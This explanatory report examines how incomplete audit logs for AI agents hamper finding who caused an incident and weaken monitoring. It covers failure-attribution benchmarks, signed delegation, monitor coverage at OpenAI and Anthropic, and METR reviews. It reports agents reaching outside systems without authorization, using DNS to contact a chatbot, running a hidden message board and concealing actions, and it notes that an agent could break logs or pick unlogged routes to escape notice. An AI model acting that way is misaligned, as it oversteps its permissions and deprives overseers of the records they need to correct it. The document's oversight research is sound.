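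A customer can tell that a change is missing from the log only if they learn of the change from another source. In *Service account API keys silently disappearing*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer reported that a key had stopped working on two occasions. Audit logging was on, but the log showed no deletion, and no colleague admitted to one. The customer asked whether OpenAI sometimes deletes keys without logging it. In a later thread, *Service Account API keys Disappearing*, a forum member pointed to OpenAI's notice about the missing entries as a possible explanation.

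That would explain the empty log but not the lost keys, and nobody in either thread established who or what had removed them. If the deletions happened during the affected period, a restored entry could confirm them but could not identify the person or program responsible. Another forum member suggested deleting a spare key on purpose to see whether the log records it. Datadog used the same method on Copilot Studio.

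Partial losses are harder to spot because the entries that still arrive make the log seem healthy. WatchGuard's *2026-01-24* (2026) reports that a background task feeding Microsoft 365 data to the company's security monitoring service failed for 56 and a half hours, while Microsoft's built-in alerts kept arriving. Customers can also cause such a gap. SANS's *What Your M365 Logs Are Not Telling You* (2026), from a security training organization, warns that a single lapsed subscription can stop the delivery of audit records for Copilot and several other products, with no sign of the loss in the remaining data.

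Failures that produce errors are noticed much faster. GitHub's *Incident Thread* (2026) describes how the company's audit log service lost its database connection on April 1 after a routine credential change went wrong. Requests to read the log failed for 4,297 API users and 127 website users. GitHub restored the service after 28 minutes, and new events arrived up to 29 minutes late.

Whether a provider can recover missing entries depends largely on where the break occurs. A permissions change at the software company Contentful stopped the delivery of some audit logs between April 30 and May 4, 2026. According to Pingoru's *Contentful incident* (2026), a copy of the company's notice on an outage-tracking site, Contentful recovered all of them, which was possible because the events had already reached storage. Microsoft's collectors had also stored their events, but only until the cache filled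 up. OpenAI's faulty service dropped its events without storing them anywhere, so the company had to infer the changes from their results.

### Losses that nobody reports

Like the defect reports on agent software, these cases can't show how often audit logs fail unnoticed, because undetected losses aren't reported. Datadog found the Copilot Studio gap only because its researchers happened to be looking at that product. If a routine restart had repaired OpenAI's service in December, there might have been no report, but the gap would still be in customers' logs.

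The published cases may also give a misleading idea of how long such losses last. Longer losses are more likely to become public because there is more time to discover them, but the longest may still be going on undiscovered.

Providers continue to report new losses. On September 28, 2026, Trigger.dev, which runs background jobs for other companies' software, announced that it was dropping log messages from those jobs while the jobs ran normally, according to Pingoru's *Trigger.dev* (2026). On November 24, the AI cloud company CoreWeave reported that it was failing to keep some audit records in two of its zones, including records of changes to resources and permissions, according to Pingoru's *CoreWeave* (2026). Pingoru lists both incidents as "minor". That label makes sense for a customer who wants to know whether the service is running, but a customer who later needed to find out who had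 changed a permission that day might find no record of it.

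## Finding out who did what from an incomplete log

Asking who was responsible for an incident can mean asking any of four questions, and in the clean-up each has a different answer:

1. Which agent acted? Subagent C ordered the deletion, and a worker carried it out.
2. Which step went wrong? The main agent planned to run subagents B and C at the same time, so C read the order dates before B had repaired them.
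3. What instruction or data led to the action? The main agent told C to remove customers who no longer ordered, and C's query returned 12,000 customers with blank dates.
4. Whose authority did the action use? It used the employee's, through the worker's database account.

An engineer trying to prevent a repeat mainly needs the second answer, while a manager deciding who is accountable mainly needs the first and fourth.

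### What each missing field hides

The intact log answers all four questions. Suppose it loses one kind of information at a time and everything else survives:

| Missing from the log | Questions the investigator can't answer | Wrong answer that the rest suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The link across the queue (row 10's parent) | All four, since nothing ties the deletion to the agents | A scheduled maintenance job deleted the records |
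| The true order of C's query and B's repair (rows 6 and 7) | Which step went wrong | C ignored dates that B had already repaired |
| What C's query asked for and returned (row 6) | What data led to the deletion and, as a result, which step went wrong | The 12,000 customers had stopped ordering, so the employee's request was too broad |
| The actor column, leaving only the database's account name | Whose authority the deletion used | The team that runs the worker ordered the deletion |

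None of these damaged logs contains an error message or an obvious gap. Two of the losses closely resemble losses in real incidents. The times that investigators reconstructed after the Hugging Face attack were too rough to order events two seconds apart, and OpenAI's restored audit entries don't show who took each action.

Other fields can sometimes make up for a missing one. Matching the customer numbers would restore the link across the queue. The numbers also appear in B's repair, so a careful reader could find the blank dates even without the query's content. Both methods depend on content that OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out by default. The actor and the parent link are a less reliable backup for each other, because the worker gets both from the same context and loses both if the queue drops it.

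### How well models find the agent and the step

People can work out what went wrong from a log, but it takes them a long time. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs from 127 systems in which several agents worked together on everyday research questions. For each run, three experts named the responsible agent and the "decisive error", the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. This took them 84 hours, about 27 minutes per run, and they marked 15–30% of their answers as uncertain.

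Zhang and colleagues then had a language model, GPT-4o, search the logs in three ways: reading the whole log at once, going through it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly halving the log and keeping the half that seemed to contain the mistake. Reading the whole log at once was best for naming the agent that made the mistake (53.5% correct). Going step by step was best for naming the step (14.2%), but random guessing would have found it about 12% of the time. On logs of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost always failed to find the step.

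The methods were better at identifying which agent caused the most failures. All three got this right in the one system that people had designed by hand. This would help an engineer decide which agent to improve, but it wouldn't help someone investigating a single incident.

*TRAIL* (2025) set a harder task, with 148 traces containing 841 errors. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) explains that TRAIL's strictest score requires a model to identify both the span where an error occurs and the type of error. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 18% on that measure for general research questions and 5% for software tasks, and three of the eight models tested couldn't take the full traces as input. Later in 2025, *AgentCompass* reported 65.7% and 25.0% on the same two kinds of task, using an easier measure that ignores the type of error.

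These results are now mainly of historical interest. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, named the right agent in 72.3% of the 184 Who&When runs and the right step in 52.7%, ahead of seven other methods. Better models explain part of the improvement. The method of repeatedly halving the log found the right step about 14% of the time in 2025, but 31.5–37.5% of the time with the three models that Deng and colleagues used. (The two studies average their results differently, so the comparison is rough.)

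The rest of the improvement comes from rebuilding links that the log doesn't contain. DeFA first matches each tool request to its result and each delegation to the work that followed. It then uses a model to identify which later steps used information from which earlier ones, follows suspected mistakes forwards and backwards along those links, and picks the mistake that best explains the failure. In one run, an agent retrieved a table of films, a second agent overlooked *Demon Slayer* when comparing two rankings, and the final answer was five films instead of six. DeFA correctly traced the error to the comparison.

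*Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found a similar benefit. A model's accuracy in naming the step rose from 46.4% with raw logs to 55.2% when it could follow such links through the run.

Scores are higher still on a newer dataset, Who&When Pro. On 300 of its text-only runs, Deng and colleagues named the right step 80.3% of the time. They named the right agent in 85.4% of the 89 multi-agent runs on which they measured this. But *ReCast* (2026) explains that the failures in Who&When Pro were made by inserting an error into a successful run, and were kept only if the run then failed. This makes the correct answer much more certain than an expert's opinion, but a planted error may stand out more than a natural one. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left out the dataset's single-agent runs because models already get nearly all of them right.

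Zhang and colleagues assume that exactly one agent acts at each step, so even a perfect score on Who&When would be little evidence that a method works for concurrent agents. *DoVer* (2025), which tests suspected causes by intervening in a run, excludes logs from agents that run asynchronously. The clean-up failed because two agents' work overlapped, and a log of turns would hide that overlap by putting B and C in some order. *CoLFA* (2026) does address logs in which different agents' steps are interleaved, and notes that it is hard to tell from chronological order which steps belong together.

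### Hiding parts of the log on purpose

Three experiments have measured the effect of removing information from a log. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded 220 failed runs in full, including the instructions and messages each agent received. They then hid those inputs and the descriptions of the task and the system, leaving only the agents' outputs. Accuracy in identifying the agent responsible for the failure fell from 66% to 54%, and accuracy in identifying the step fell from 30% to 17%.

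Who&When's logs contain only outputs. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of its failures from those logs, which may have lowered the scores above. Production logs can easily omit inputs too, because OpenTelemetry's conventions make recording prompts opt-in.

Zhu and Pu (2026), in *TelemetrySuffBench*, ran a more controlled test. They generated artificial runs in which a chain of components has to update one record, such as a customer's order. At one component, their software swapped in a reference to the wrong record. The reference was valid, so nothing failed until a later component had used it and a final check found that the wrong record had changed. Zhu and Pu hid different fields from the same runs and asked five models where the wrong reference had come from:

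| What the models could see | Correct step named, across five models |
|---|---|
| Everything | 40–100% |
| Everything except parent links and similar relations | 56–100% |
| Everything except the table showing which record each reference meant | 9–66% |
| Everything except the reference that each component chose | 0% |

In a related test, the models saw only the fields that map directly onto OpenTelemetry's general conventions. They recognized almost every failed run but named the right step at most 0.5% of the time. In 99% of cases they blamed the step that updated the wrong record, although that step had only followed the reference it received. Anyone reasoning the same way would blame the worker for the clean-up. Zhu and Pu chose those fields conservatively, though, and the models would probably do better if the log also included the optional content.

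Removing the parent links did little harm and even helped some models. The events stayed in order and each run was a single workflow, so the order probably made up for much of the missing structure. I wouldn't expect the same result from a log that mixes the steps of twenty subagents.

Zhu and Pu also built pairs of runs that had different causes but looked identical in the visible log. The only correct answer was that the evidence was insufficient, and the instructions allowed models to say so. When the log held plenty of other detail, Claude Opus 5 named a cause in 12.5% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.4% and GPT-5.5 in 87.5%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max did so in every case. When the log held little detail, none of the five named a cause. An investigator who relies on a model may therefore get a confident answer from a detailed log that lacks the field needed to identify the cause.

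Asking the models to first rule out other explanations reduced those rates to 0%, 13.9% and 38.9% for the first three models and had no effect on the other two. It also made GPT-5.6 Sol decline to name a cause more often when the log did contain the answer, in 34.0% of those cases, up from 24.3%.

In the third experiment, *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) removed the agents' names from Who&When logs. Accuracy in naming the responsible agent fell from 54.3% to 4.2% for the best method and to zero for the other two. This drop was partly inevitable, since the logs no longer contained the names the model had to return. But accuracy in identifying the step also fell, from 25.5% to 10.3% for the method that reads step by step, so the names had also helped the model follow what was happening.

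Nian and colleagues propose a way to identify agents when a log has lost their names. Each agent has a secret key that slightly changes its choice of words, and someone who holds the keys can later detect which agent wrote which passage. In logs without names, this signal raised accuracy in identifying the responsible agent to 21.5–24.5%, depending on how the model read the log. Every agent must cooperate in advance for the method to work, and heavy rewriting of the text weakens the signal.

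All three experiments hide or scramble information about steps that stay in the log. No published test seems to delete whole entries, as a crash or a full queue would, or break the links between agents running in parallel. Who&When Pro would be a good starting point for such a test because the causes of its failures are already known. Researchers could delete 1% of the entries, either at random or in one consecutive block, and compare how often a model still finds the planted error.

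### When the log is complete but the cause is unclear

Even a log with every entry and every link may not show what caused a failure. In the clean-up, at least three changes would have saved the records: running B before C, having C check whether customers with blank dates had ordered by phone, or having the worker check the dates again before deleting anything. Each change suggests a different cause, and the log supports all three equally well.

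Researchers use different rules to choose among such explanations. Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest mistake, which here is the main agent's plan. Chen and colleagues choose the point at which failure became inevitable. If the worker's job had included checking the list, they would blame the worker for missing the last chance to prevent the damage. Two investigators could therefore read the same complete log correctly and still blame different agents.

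Experts also disagree when they apply the same rule. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, initial agreement among the experts who labelled Chen and colleagues' runs was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) addresses this with 289 expert-labelled cases that allow for more than one view of the cause.

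A log can also record where information came from without showing whether an agent used it correctly. In an example from *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026), a program correctly finds that Braintree and Honolulu are the two birthplaces of US presidents that are farthest apart, but the next agent misreads the result as Honolulu and Quincy. A perfect link between those steps would show that the agent used the program's result, but not that it misread it. In the paper's tests, information about such links gave mixed results on its own. Checking whether each agent had used its source faithfully raised accuracy by a further 2.4–3.4 percentage points.

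Subagent C's written reasoning could include the sentence "a blank date means the customer never ordered", but the model wrote that sentence too, and it may not be the real reason for the query. Ding and colleagues describe how an agent can save a procedure from one successful run and repeat it where it no longer fits. If C had saved its query weeks earlier, while working on a database where blank dates did mean no orders, the cause would lie in that earlier session. C might write the same explanation whether it was reusing a saved query or had worked out a new one.

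A more direct test is to change the suspected cause and run the work again. Chen and colleagues gave their investigating agent a working copy of each system so it could rerun the steps it suspected. Its accuracy in naming the responsible step rose only from 30.3% to 33.3%, and its accuracy in naming the responsible agent barely changed. However, most of the replays covered single steps, and longer experiments might achieve more.

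Replay works only if someone can restore the conditions of the original run. For the clean-up, that requires a copy of the database from before B filled in the dates. An investigator can't restore a website that has since changed, or safely repeat a payment.

Concurrency makes replay less conclusive. If B happens to finish first in the rerun, nothing goes wrong, and the investigator may conclude that the plan was sound. If the original plan leads to the deletion in three out of ten reruns, for example, a single rerun has a 70% chance of showing no problem. The investigator therefore has to rerun the plan many times or force the two subagents to act in the original order, which is possible only if the log recorded that order correctly.

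### One account, many agents

The fourth question, about authority, is hard to answer because many agents may share the worker's account. If they do, the database's log shows the same name beside every deletion, however complete the log is, and the company can't block one misbehaving agent at the database without blocking the others.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes responsibility as a chain that can run from a user through an agent and a tool to an outside service. In its example, agent A gives a task to agent B, which uses another company's add-on to request sensitive data. The log shows B's request, but not that A started the task or that B chose the add-on during the run. An investigator who looks only at that entry would hold only B responsible.

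Logging more events doesn't make up for a missing field. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field missing from all the relevant entries, nobody can determine from the log whether an agent broke the rule. Their result is much like Zhao's lemma on identical records.

The simplest remedy is to give each agent its own identifier and, where possible, its own login. The database could then record "subagent C" instead of "worker". Separate logins take some administration, because subagents may exist for only a few minutes and each needs a login that expires soon afterwards. An identifier passed along as a plain label takes less work, but any program along the route could change it. Neither method shows who gave the agent its instructions.

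Signed delegation is meant to fill that gap. In the clean-up, it could work like this:

1. The employee's software signs a statement that the main agent may clean up old customer records.
2. The main agent signs a narrower statement that subagent C may delete customers who no longer order.
3. C attaches both statements to the deletion job and signs the job.
4. The worker passes everything to the database, which checks the signatures and stores them with the deletion.

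The database's log would then list the employee, the main agent and subagent C, even if the trace had broken at the queue. Nobody could later add or remove a name without the matching key.

Signing adds little delay compared with a model call. Nian and colleagues cite tests of Aegis, a program that checks every tool call before it runs and keeps a signed record. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. False alarms might be a greater nuisance, since Aegis wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. But Aegis records only the agent that made the call and its session, not the whole chain of delegation, so the 8.3 milliseconds doesn't include the time needed to pass signed statements along and check them.

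Most of that work is organizational. Every service has to accept the statements, and one that doesn't will still record only an account name. Someone also has to decide how long a statement remains valid. The deletion job waited four minutes in its queue, so a two-minute limit would have stopped it, while a limit of several days would give a thief more time to use a stolen statement. A worker that combines three requests into one deletion also has to attach three chains and show which records belong to each.

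A signature shows whose key approved an action, but not who controlled the agent at the time. If a malicious web page tricks subagent C into deleting records, C's signature is still valid. Nian and colleagues point out that one proposed system of signed delegation covers only the moment of authorization, not the retries, approvals and further handoffs that follow. Ding and colleagues warn that an agent may also keep using a stored login long after the user meant its access to end.

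In the clean-up, every signature would be valid, because the employee asked for old records to be removed and the main agent told C to remove customers who no longer ordered. The chain would correctly show that the authority came from the employee. But the employee never saw the list of 12,000 customers, and the damage came from the main agent's decision to run two subagents at once.

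## Oversight that relies on logs

The investigations described so far began after somebody noticed a problem. Companies also use action logs to detect problems, by having software, employees or outsiders read what their agents did. None of these readers can judge an action that was not logged, and most of them see only part of the log.

### Who reads the logs

An automated monitor is usually a language model that reads agents' transcripts, during the work or soon after it, and alerts a person when something looks wrong. These monitors can be fast. In a case cited in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026), an OpenAI agent used DNS, the internet's address-lookup system, to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to end the run.

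A monitor covers only the agents that somebody has connected to it. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes how an employee of METR and one of Redwood Research examined OpenAI's internal monitoring over three weeks in July and August 2026. They could read the company's code and the monitor's configuration, and they interviewed about a dozen staff. Even with that access, their estimate of the share of internal agent traffic eligible for monitoring ranged from 75% to 94%, counting only models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). The estimate describes the system as it stood on July 21, before changes that OpenAI was already making.

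An action can therefore be logged without anyone reading the record of it. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a case from the summer of 2026 at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic found these in August while collecting material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January.

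It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. Claude found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but four known cases are a small test, because a scan that finds only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in sixteen.

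Human reviewers usually read only a sample of the log. If a reviewer picks 300 entries at random and finds nothing harmful, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the *logged* actions are harmful. But the sample provides no information about actions that never reached the log. If a fifth of all actions are missing, the harmful share of all actions could in principle be as high as 21%. A share that high is unlikely, but reading more entries can't bring the limit below 20%.

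Companies control what outside auditors can see and what they can publish. Wijk and colleagues could at least measure the gaps in OpenAI's transcripts by tracing messages from the board. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but the public can't check them against that evidence. METR wants outside investigators of serious incidents to be able to read complete transcripts, interview staff and run the models themselves, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior*.

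Some harm also can't be seen in any single transcript. *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) points out that monitoring more agents produces more records without necessarily showing how the agents' actions are connected, so a reviewer can understand one task and miss how a discovery in it shaped another. A monitor that receives one transcript at a time would miss the clash between subagents B and C in the clean-up, even if the log were perfect.

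### The chance of catching a harmful action

For a monitor that reads everything in the log, the basic relation is a product:

chance of catching a harmful action = chance that the log contains it × chance that the monitor recognises it there

The table applies this to two monitors. The 94% and 75% rows use the two ends of the OpenAI estimate and treat traffic the monitor does not cover as if it were missing from the log.

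| Harmful actions that reach the monitor | Caught if it recognises 90% | Caught if it recognises 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 89% | 98% |
| 94% | 85% | 93% |
| 80% | 72% | 79% |
| 75% | 68% | 74% |

If 80% of harmful actions reach a monitor, even a perfect monitor can catch only 80% of them. When coverage (the share of harmful actions that reach the monitor) is 80% and recognition (the share of those it identifies) is 90%, raising recognition to 99% increases the share caught by about 7 percentage points, while raising coverage to 99% increases it by about 17. Developers routinely test how well a monitor recognises bad behaviour in transcripts they give it, but those tests don't measure coverage.

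Sampled review adds a third factor, the share of entries that people read. If the log records 99% of actions, and reviewers read 2% of the entries and recognize 90% of the harmful actions they read about, they have a 1.8% chance of catching a given harmful action.

The factors also affect each other, because an entry can be in the log but lack information a reader needs. Suppose the log contains 99% of harmful deletions, but only half of those entries include the customer numbers. A monitor that recognises 90% of the entries with customer numbers and 20% of those without would catch 0.99 × (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 54%, of harmful deletions, while a company that counted entries would report 99% coverage.

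Gaps in the logs also cause false alarms. A monitor might flag every deletion that has no recorded request, but at TikTok more than half of such calls were legitimate. Reviewers who keep finding harmless maintenance jobs will start to skim the alerts.

### Why average coverage can mislead

The first factor in the formula is the coverage of *harmful* actions, which can be much lower than the coverage of all actions. Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions. The log records 99.9% of the 99,000 that happen in normal conditions, and 60% of the 1,000 that happen in runs that crash or overload something. The log then contains 99,501 actions, or 99.5%.

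If half of the harmful actions occur in the troubled runs, the log contains only about 80% of them (the average of 99.9% and 60%), and the 90% monitor catches 72% of all harmful actions. So a company could correctly report 99.5% coverage and still fall in the third row of the table.

These numbers are invented, but there are reasons to expect the pattern. An agent that deletes the wrong files or exhausts a machine's memory can destroy its own unsent log entries. An agent that is stuck tends to retry, which adds load. Links are also more likely to be missing in long chains and on rarely used calls, which an agent may well use when it improvises. And an agent trying to avoid notice can choose the unlogged route, which would make the average irrelevant.

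Logs can also cover the most important actions better than the rest. Databases often log every deletion but not every read, and a company may log the use of its most dangerous tools most thoroughly. Overseers therefore have to measure coverage of the actions that matter separately.

### Measuring what is missing

The easiest method is an alert on falling log volume. It works better on ratios, such as jobs started to jobs accepted, than on totals, which also fall when there is less work. If a queue accepted 500 jobs yesterday and the log shows only 430 of them starting, up to 70 start entries are missing, and any other jobs in the gap are still waiting or have failed. The alert should cover each type of event separately, as OpenAI's now does after a silent loss of audit entries. Such an alert can't detect a constant loss, because the volume never falls if a queue has dropped the context since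 it was installed.

An operator can detect constant losses by planting test actions. The operator sends harmless actions, each with a unique marker, along a route and counts how many arrive in the log with the right parent, content and actor. If 300 out of 300 arrive, the operator can be 95% confident that the route loses fewer than 1% of actions. Showing that it loses fewer than 0.1% takes about 3,000 test actions with no losses. The result applies only to that route under those conditions, so some tests should run at peak load, some in parallel, and some in a process that the operator kills halfway through.

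Planted actions can also imitate harm, which tests the log and the monitor together. For example, if an operator plants 100 fake mass deletions in a copy of the database, and 88 reach the log and the monitor flags 79 of those, the combined detection rate is 79%, and logging caused 12 of the 21 misses. This test covers only the kinds of harm people have thought of, on the routes they know about.

The third method compares the action log with a second record. A model provider's bill lists how many calls the company paid for, and the target system, such as a database or mail server, keeps its own log. If the provider billed 50,000 calls and the action log contains 48,500, at least 3% of the billed calls are missing. Matching individual identifiers is safer than comparing totals, because a retry logged twice would offset a call that was never logged. The bill also has to come from a separate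 count, which Microsoft's signing service did not have.

Matching in both directions even gives an estimate of what both records missed. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. Suppose the action log contains 900 deletions, the database's log contains 950, and 880 appear in both:

- The action log contains 880 of the database's 950, so its coverage is about 92.6%.
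- The database's log contains 880 of the other's 900, or about 97.8%.
- The estimated true total is 900 × 950 / 880, or about 972.
- The two logs together contain 970 different deletions, so about two are missing from both.

This assumes that the two records lose entries independently. If one overloaded network carries both, they tend to lose the same deletions, and the true number missing from both is higher than two. It also assumes that the operator has a second record. There is usually none for an agent's reasoning, and the bill may be the only one for a subagent that calls no outside system.

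### Stop or carry on when logging fails

A company that can detect a logging failure still has to decide what its agents should do during one. Software engineers call the two options failing open, where work continues without a record, and failing closed, where it stops.

Ordinary tracing fails open, meaning that the program keeps running when logging fails, and there are good reasons for agents to do the same. If agents can't work without the log, every logging failure interrupts the business. A logging service that is available 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year, and an outsider could halt a company's agents by overloading its log. Stopping an agent partway through a task can also leave records wrong, for example if it has subtracted stock from one warehouse but not yet added it to another.

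The argument for stopping is that agents can do a lot unobserved. A hundred agents that each act every five seconds take 72,000 actions during an hour's outage. The first factor in the formula is zero for that hour, so the quality of the monitor makes no difference. An agent (or an attacker who controls one) that learned that agents keep running during outages would also have a reason to break the log before misbehaving. A human employee who works through an outage can at least be asked about it the next day.

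Most of the conflict disappears if the rule depends on the action. While the log is down, agents can keep reading files and drafting text, saving their entries locally until it recovers. Deleting records, paying money and sending email can wait, because nobody can reliably undo them. In the clean-up, this rule would have kept the deletion job queued longer, which would not have hurt the company, since the records were supposedly old.

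The harness or a gateway, not the agent, has to enforce the rule and wait for the log to confirm each entry before allowing the action. Without that confirmation, the rule fails when entries are lost silently, as in OpenAI's loss of audit events, which is when it is most needed. Waiting slows each risky action slightly, and some harmless deletions will be late.

### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act has the most specific legal duties on logging. They apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those used in hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, so an agent that tidies customer records would probably fall outside them. Three provisions matter here:

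- Article 12 requires that a high-risk system technically allow the automatic recording of events over its lifetime. The logging has to enable the recording of events relevant to spotting risks, to monitoring after the system goes on sale, and to monitoring by the organization that uses it.
- Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs that are under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.
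- Article 26 puts a similar six-month duty on the organization that uses the system.

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month. They are now due to apply on December 2, 2027 for the uses that the Act lists and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

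The six-month standard is measurable, but it covers only how long a company keeps a log, not how much the log contains. Six months may also be too short. Anthropic found its January incident in August, by which time a company that deleted transcripts after exactly six months would no longer have had the relevant ones. The phrase "under its control" excludes records held by other companies' tools, which investigators often need as a second record.

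Article 12 comes closest to setting a standard of completeness in its rules for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. Logs from these systems must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The rules list these required fields but don't specify what share of uses may be missing from the logs or how anyone should check.

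The 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), has a broader scope and no legal force. Its more than 100 contributors came from AI companies, governments, universities and civil society in 13 countries. A companion report on agents lists ten principles for managing their risks, including auditability and "traceable identity", which concerns who acted. The executive summary gives no number for either principle. It acknowledges that practices are much more mature for some principles than for others, and that work on systems of many agents is still at the research stage.

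An operator could meet the Act's retention rule with a log that omits a fifth of its agents' deletions, and might not know about the omissions. Whether that log would also meet Article 12 would depend on how a regulator interpreted the word "relevant". A measurable rule would be easy to write. For example, it could require at least 99% of planted deletions to appear in the log within five minutes, with their content, actor and parent, in tests run at peak load. The percentage would be somewhat arbitrary, but an inspector could check compliance in an afternoon.

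### What OpenAI promised after July 2026

OpenAI published its plans on August 26 in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report. Monitoring is one of the plans' four main parts, along with containment, alignment and incident response. OpenAI promises better monitoring and alerting across its research infrastructure, wider monitoring of models' written reasoning, and a central process for responding to incidents. Singh reports that OpenAI is also clarifying who can stop an evaluation and who can allow it to resume.

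Some evidence supports the promise on reasoning. OpenAI ran its current monitor over the records of the incident and found that it would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. The monitor was not running during those evaluations, so in terms of the formula, coverage was zero, although recognition might have been good. But a test on a known incident is easier than a live one, because the people who run it already know what the monitor should find and the test can use only the transcripts that survived.

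Better logs would have fixed only part of the problem. On July 5, OpenAI's responders investigated an outage of Artifactory and found an unauthorized user, unauthorized storage areas and plugins that could run commands. They took the system offline, preserved its storage and blocked the weakness. Other staff had known about the agents' message board there since June 27, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detection and response did not understand at the time that the board existed or why it mattered. The evaluations resumed on July 7, and agents had a new board the next day. People had read the records but had not combined what they knew, so the promised central process may matter as much as the additional monitoring.

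Outsiders can't yet tell how much has improved. A new estimate, compared with the earlier one of 75% to 94%, would show whether the monitor now reaches more of the company's agents.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of the risks from its own models. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend, as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

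Monitoring is one of several supports for that rating. The table of contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the claims in the argument. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. Other claims are that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage if it existed. Some of the safeguards described in an appendix use records of what agents have done. Others, such as sandboxes and blocking classifiers, can prevent an action and so don't depend on a log.

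Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that argument for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but they agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of the safeguards or the training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

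The review is modest evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which is the company's account of its monitoring, and not from the logs. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

Other disclosures in the same report fit their doubts about monitoring. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists one case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report's security content, highlights an eleven-month gap in one of the company's classifiers, related to chemical and biological weapons, that Anthropic had not noticed earlier. These cases aren't missing log entries, but they matter for the same reason, because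 something happened outside a reader's view for a time.

If METR is right about what supports the "low" rating, gaps in Anthropic's monitoring have little effect on it today. They would matter more as models became more capable, because the argument from limited capabilities would weaken and the rating would have to rely on monitoring more than the reviewers think it can now.

### When a partial log is enough

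Incomplete logs are still useful for oversight. Rein notes that the recent incidents left a great deal of evidence in logs and written reasoning, which made them much easier to notice. Serious misbehaviour often takes many steps, and a monitor needs to catch only one. If an attack involves 50 harmful actions and the monitor has an independent 10% chance of catching each, the probability that it catches at least one is 1 − 0.9^50, or 99.5%. The attackers of Hugging Face left thousands of traces. A random sample is enough to answer questions about recurring behaviour, such as which agent fails most often.

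That calculation assumes that each action has an independent chance of being caught. If all 50 actions pass through the same unlogged tool, the monitor catches none of them, and it would catch none of 500 either. The calculation also doesn't help with a harm that takes a single step, such as deleting the records of 12,000 customers. An incident that left no evidence would not be among the known incidents.

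The evidence in past cases also came from agents that were mostly poor at hiding. Rein argues that a record of an agent's behaviour helps against a hostile agent only if the agent can't interfere with the record, and that companies should protect their recording systems like other critical security systems. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. According to The Decoder, in some of these incidents the agents tried to hide what they had done.

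How complete a log must be depends mainly on whether the reader wants to show that something happened or that it didn't. One surviving transcript was enough to establish that Claude had broken into a fourth organization's systems. Anthropic had to search 481 million transcripts to conclude that Claude had not broken into a fifth's, and that conclusion covers only the runs whose transcripts it had kept.
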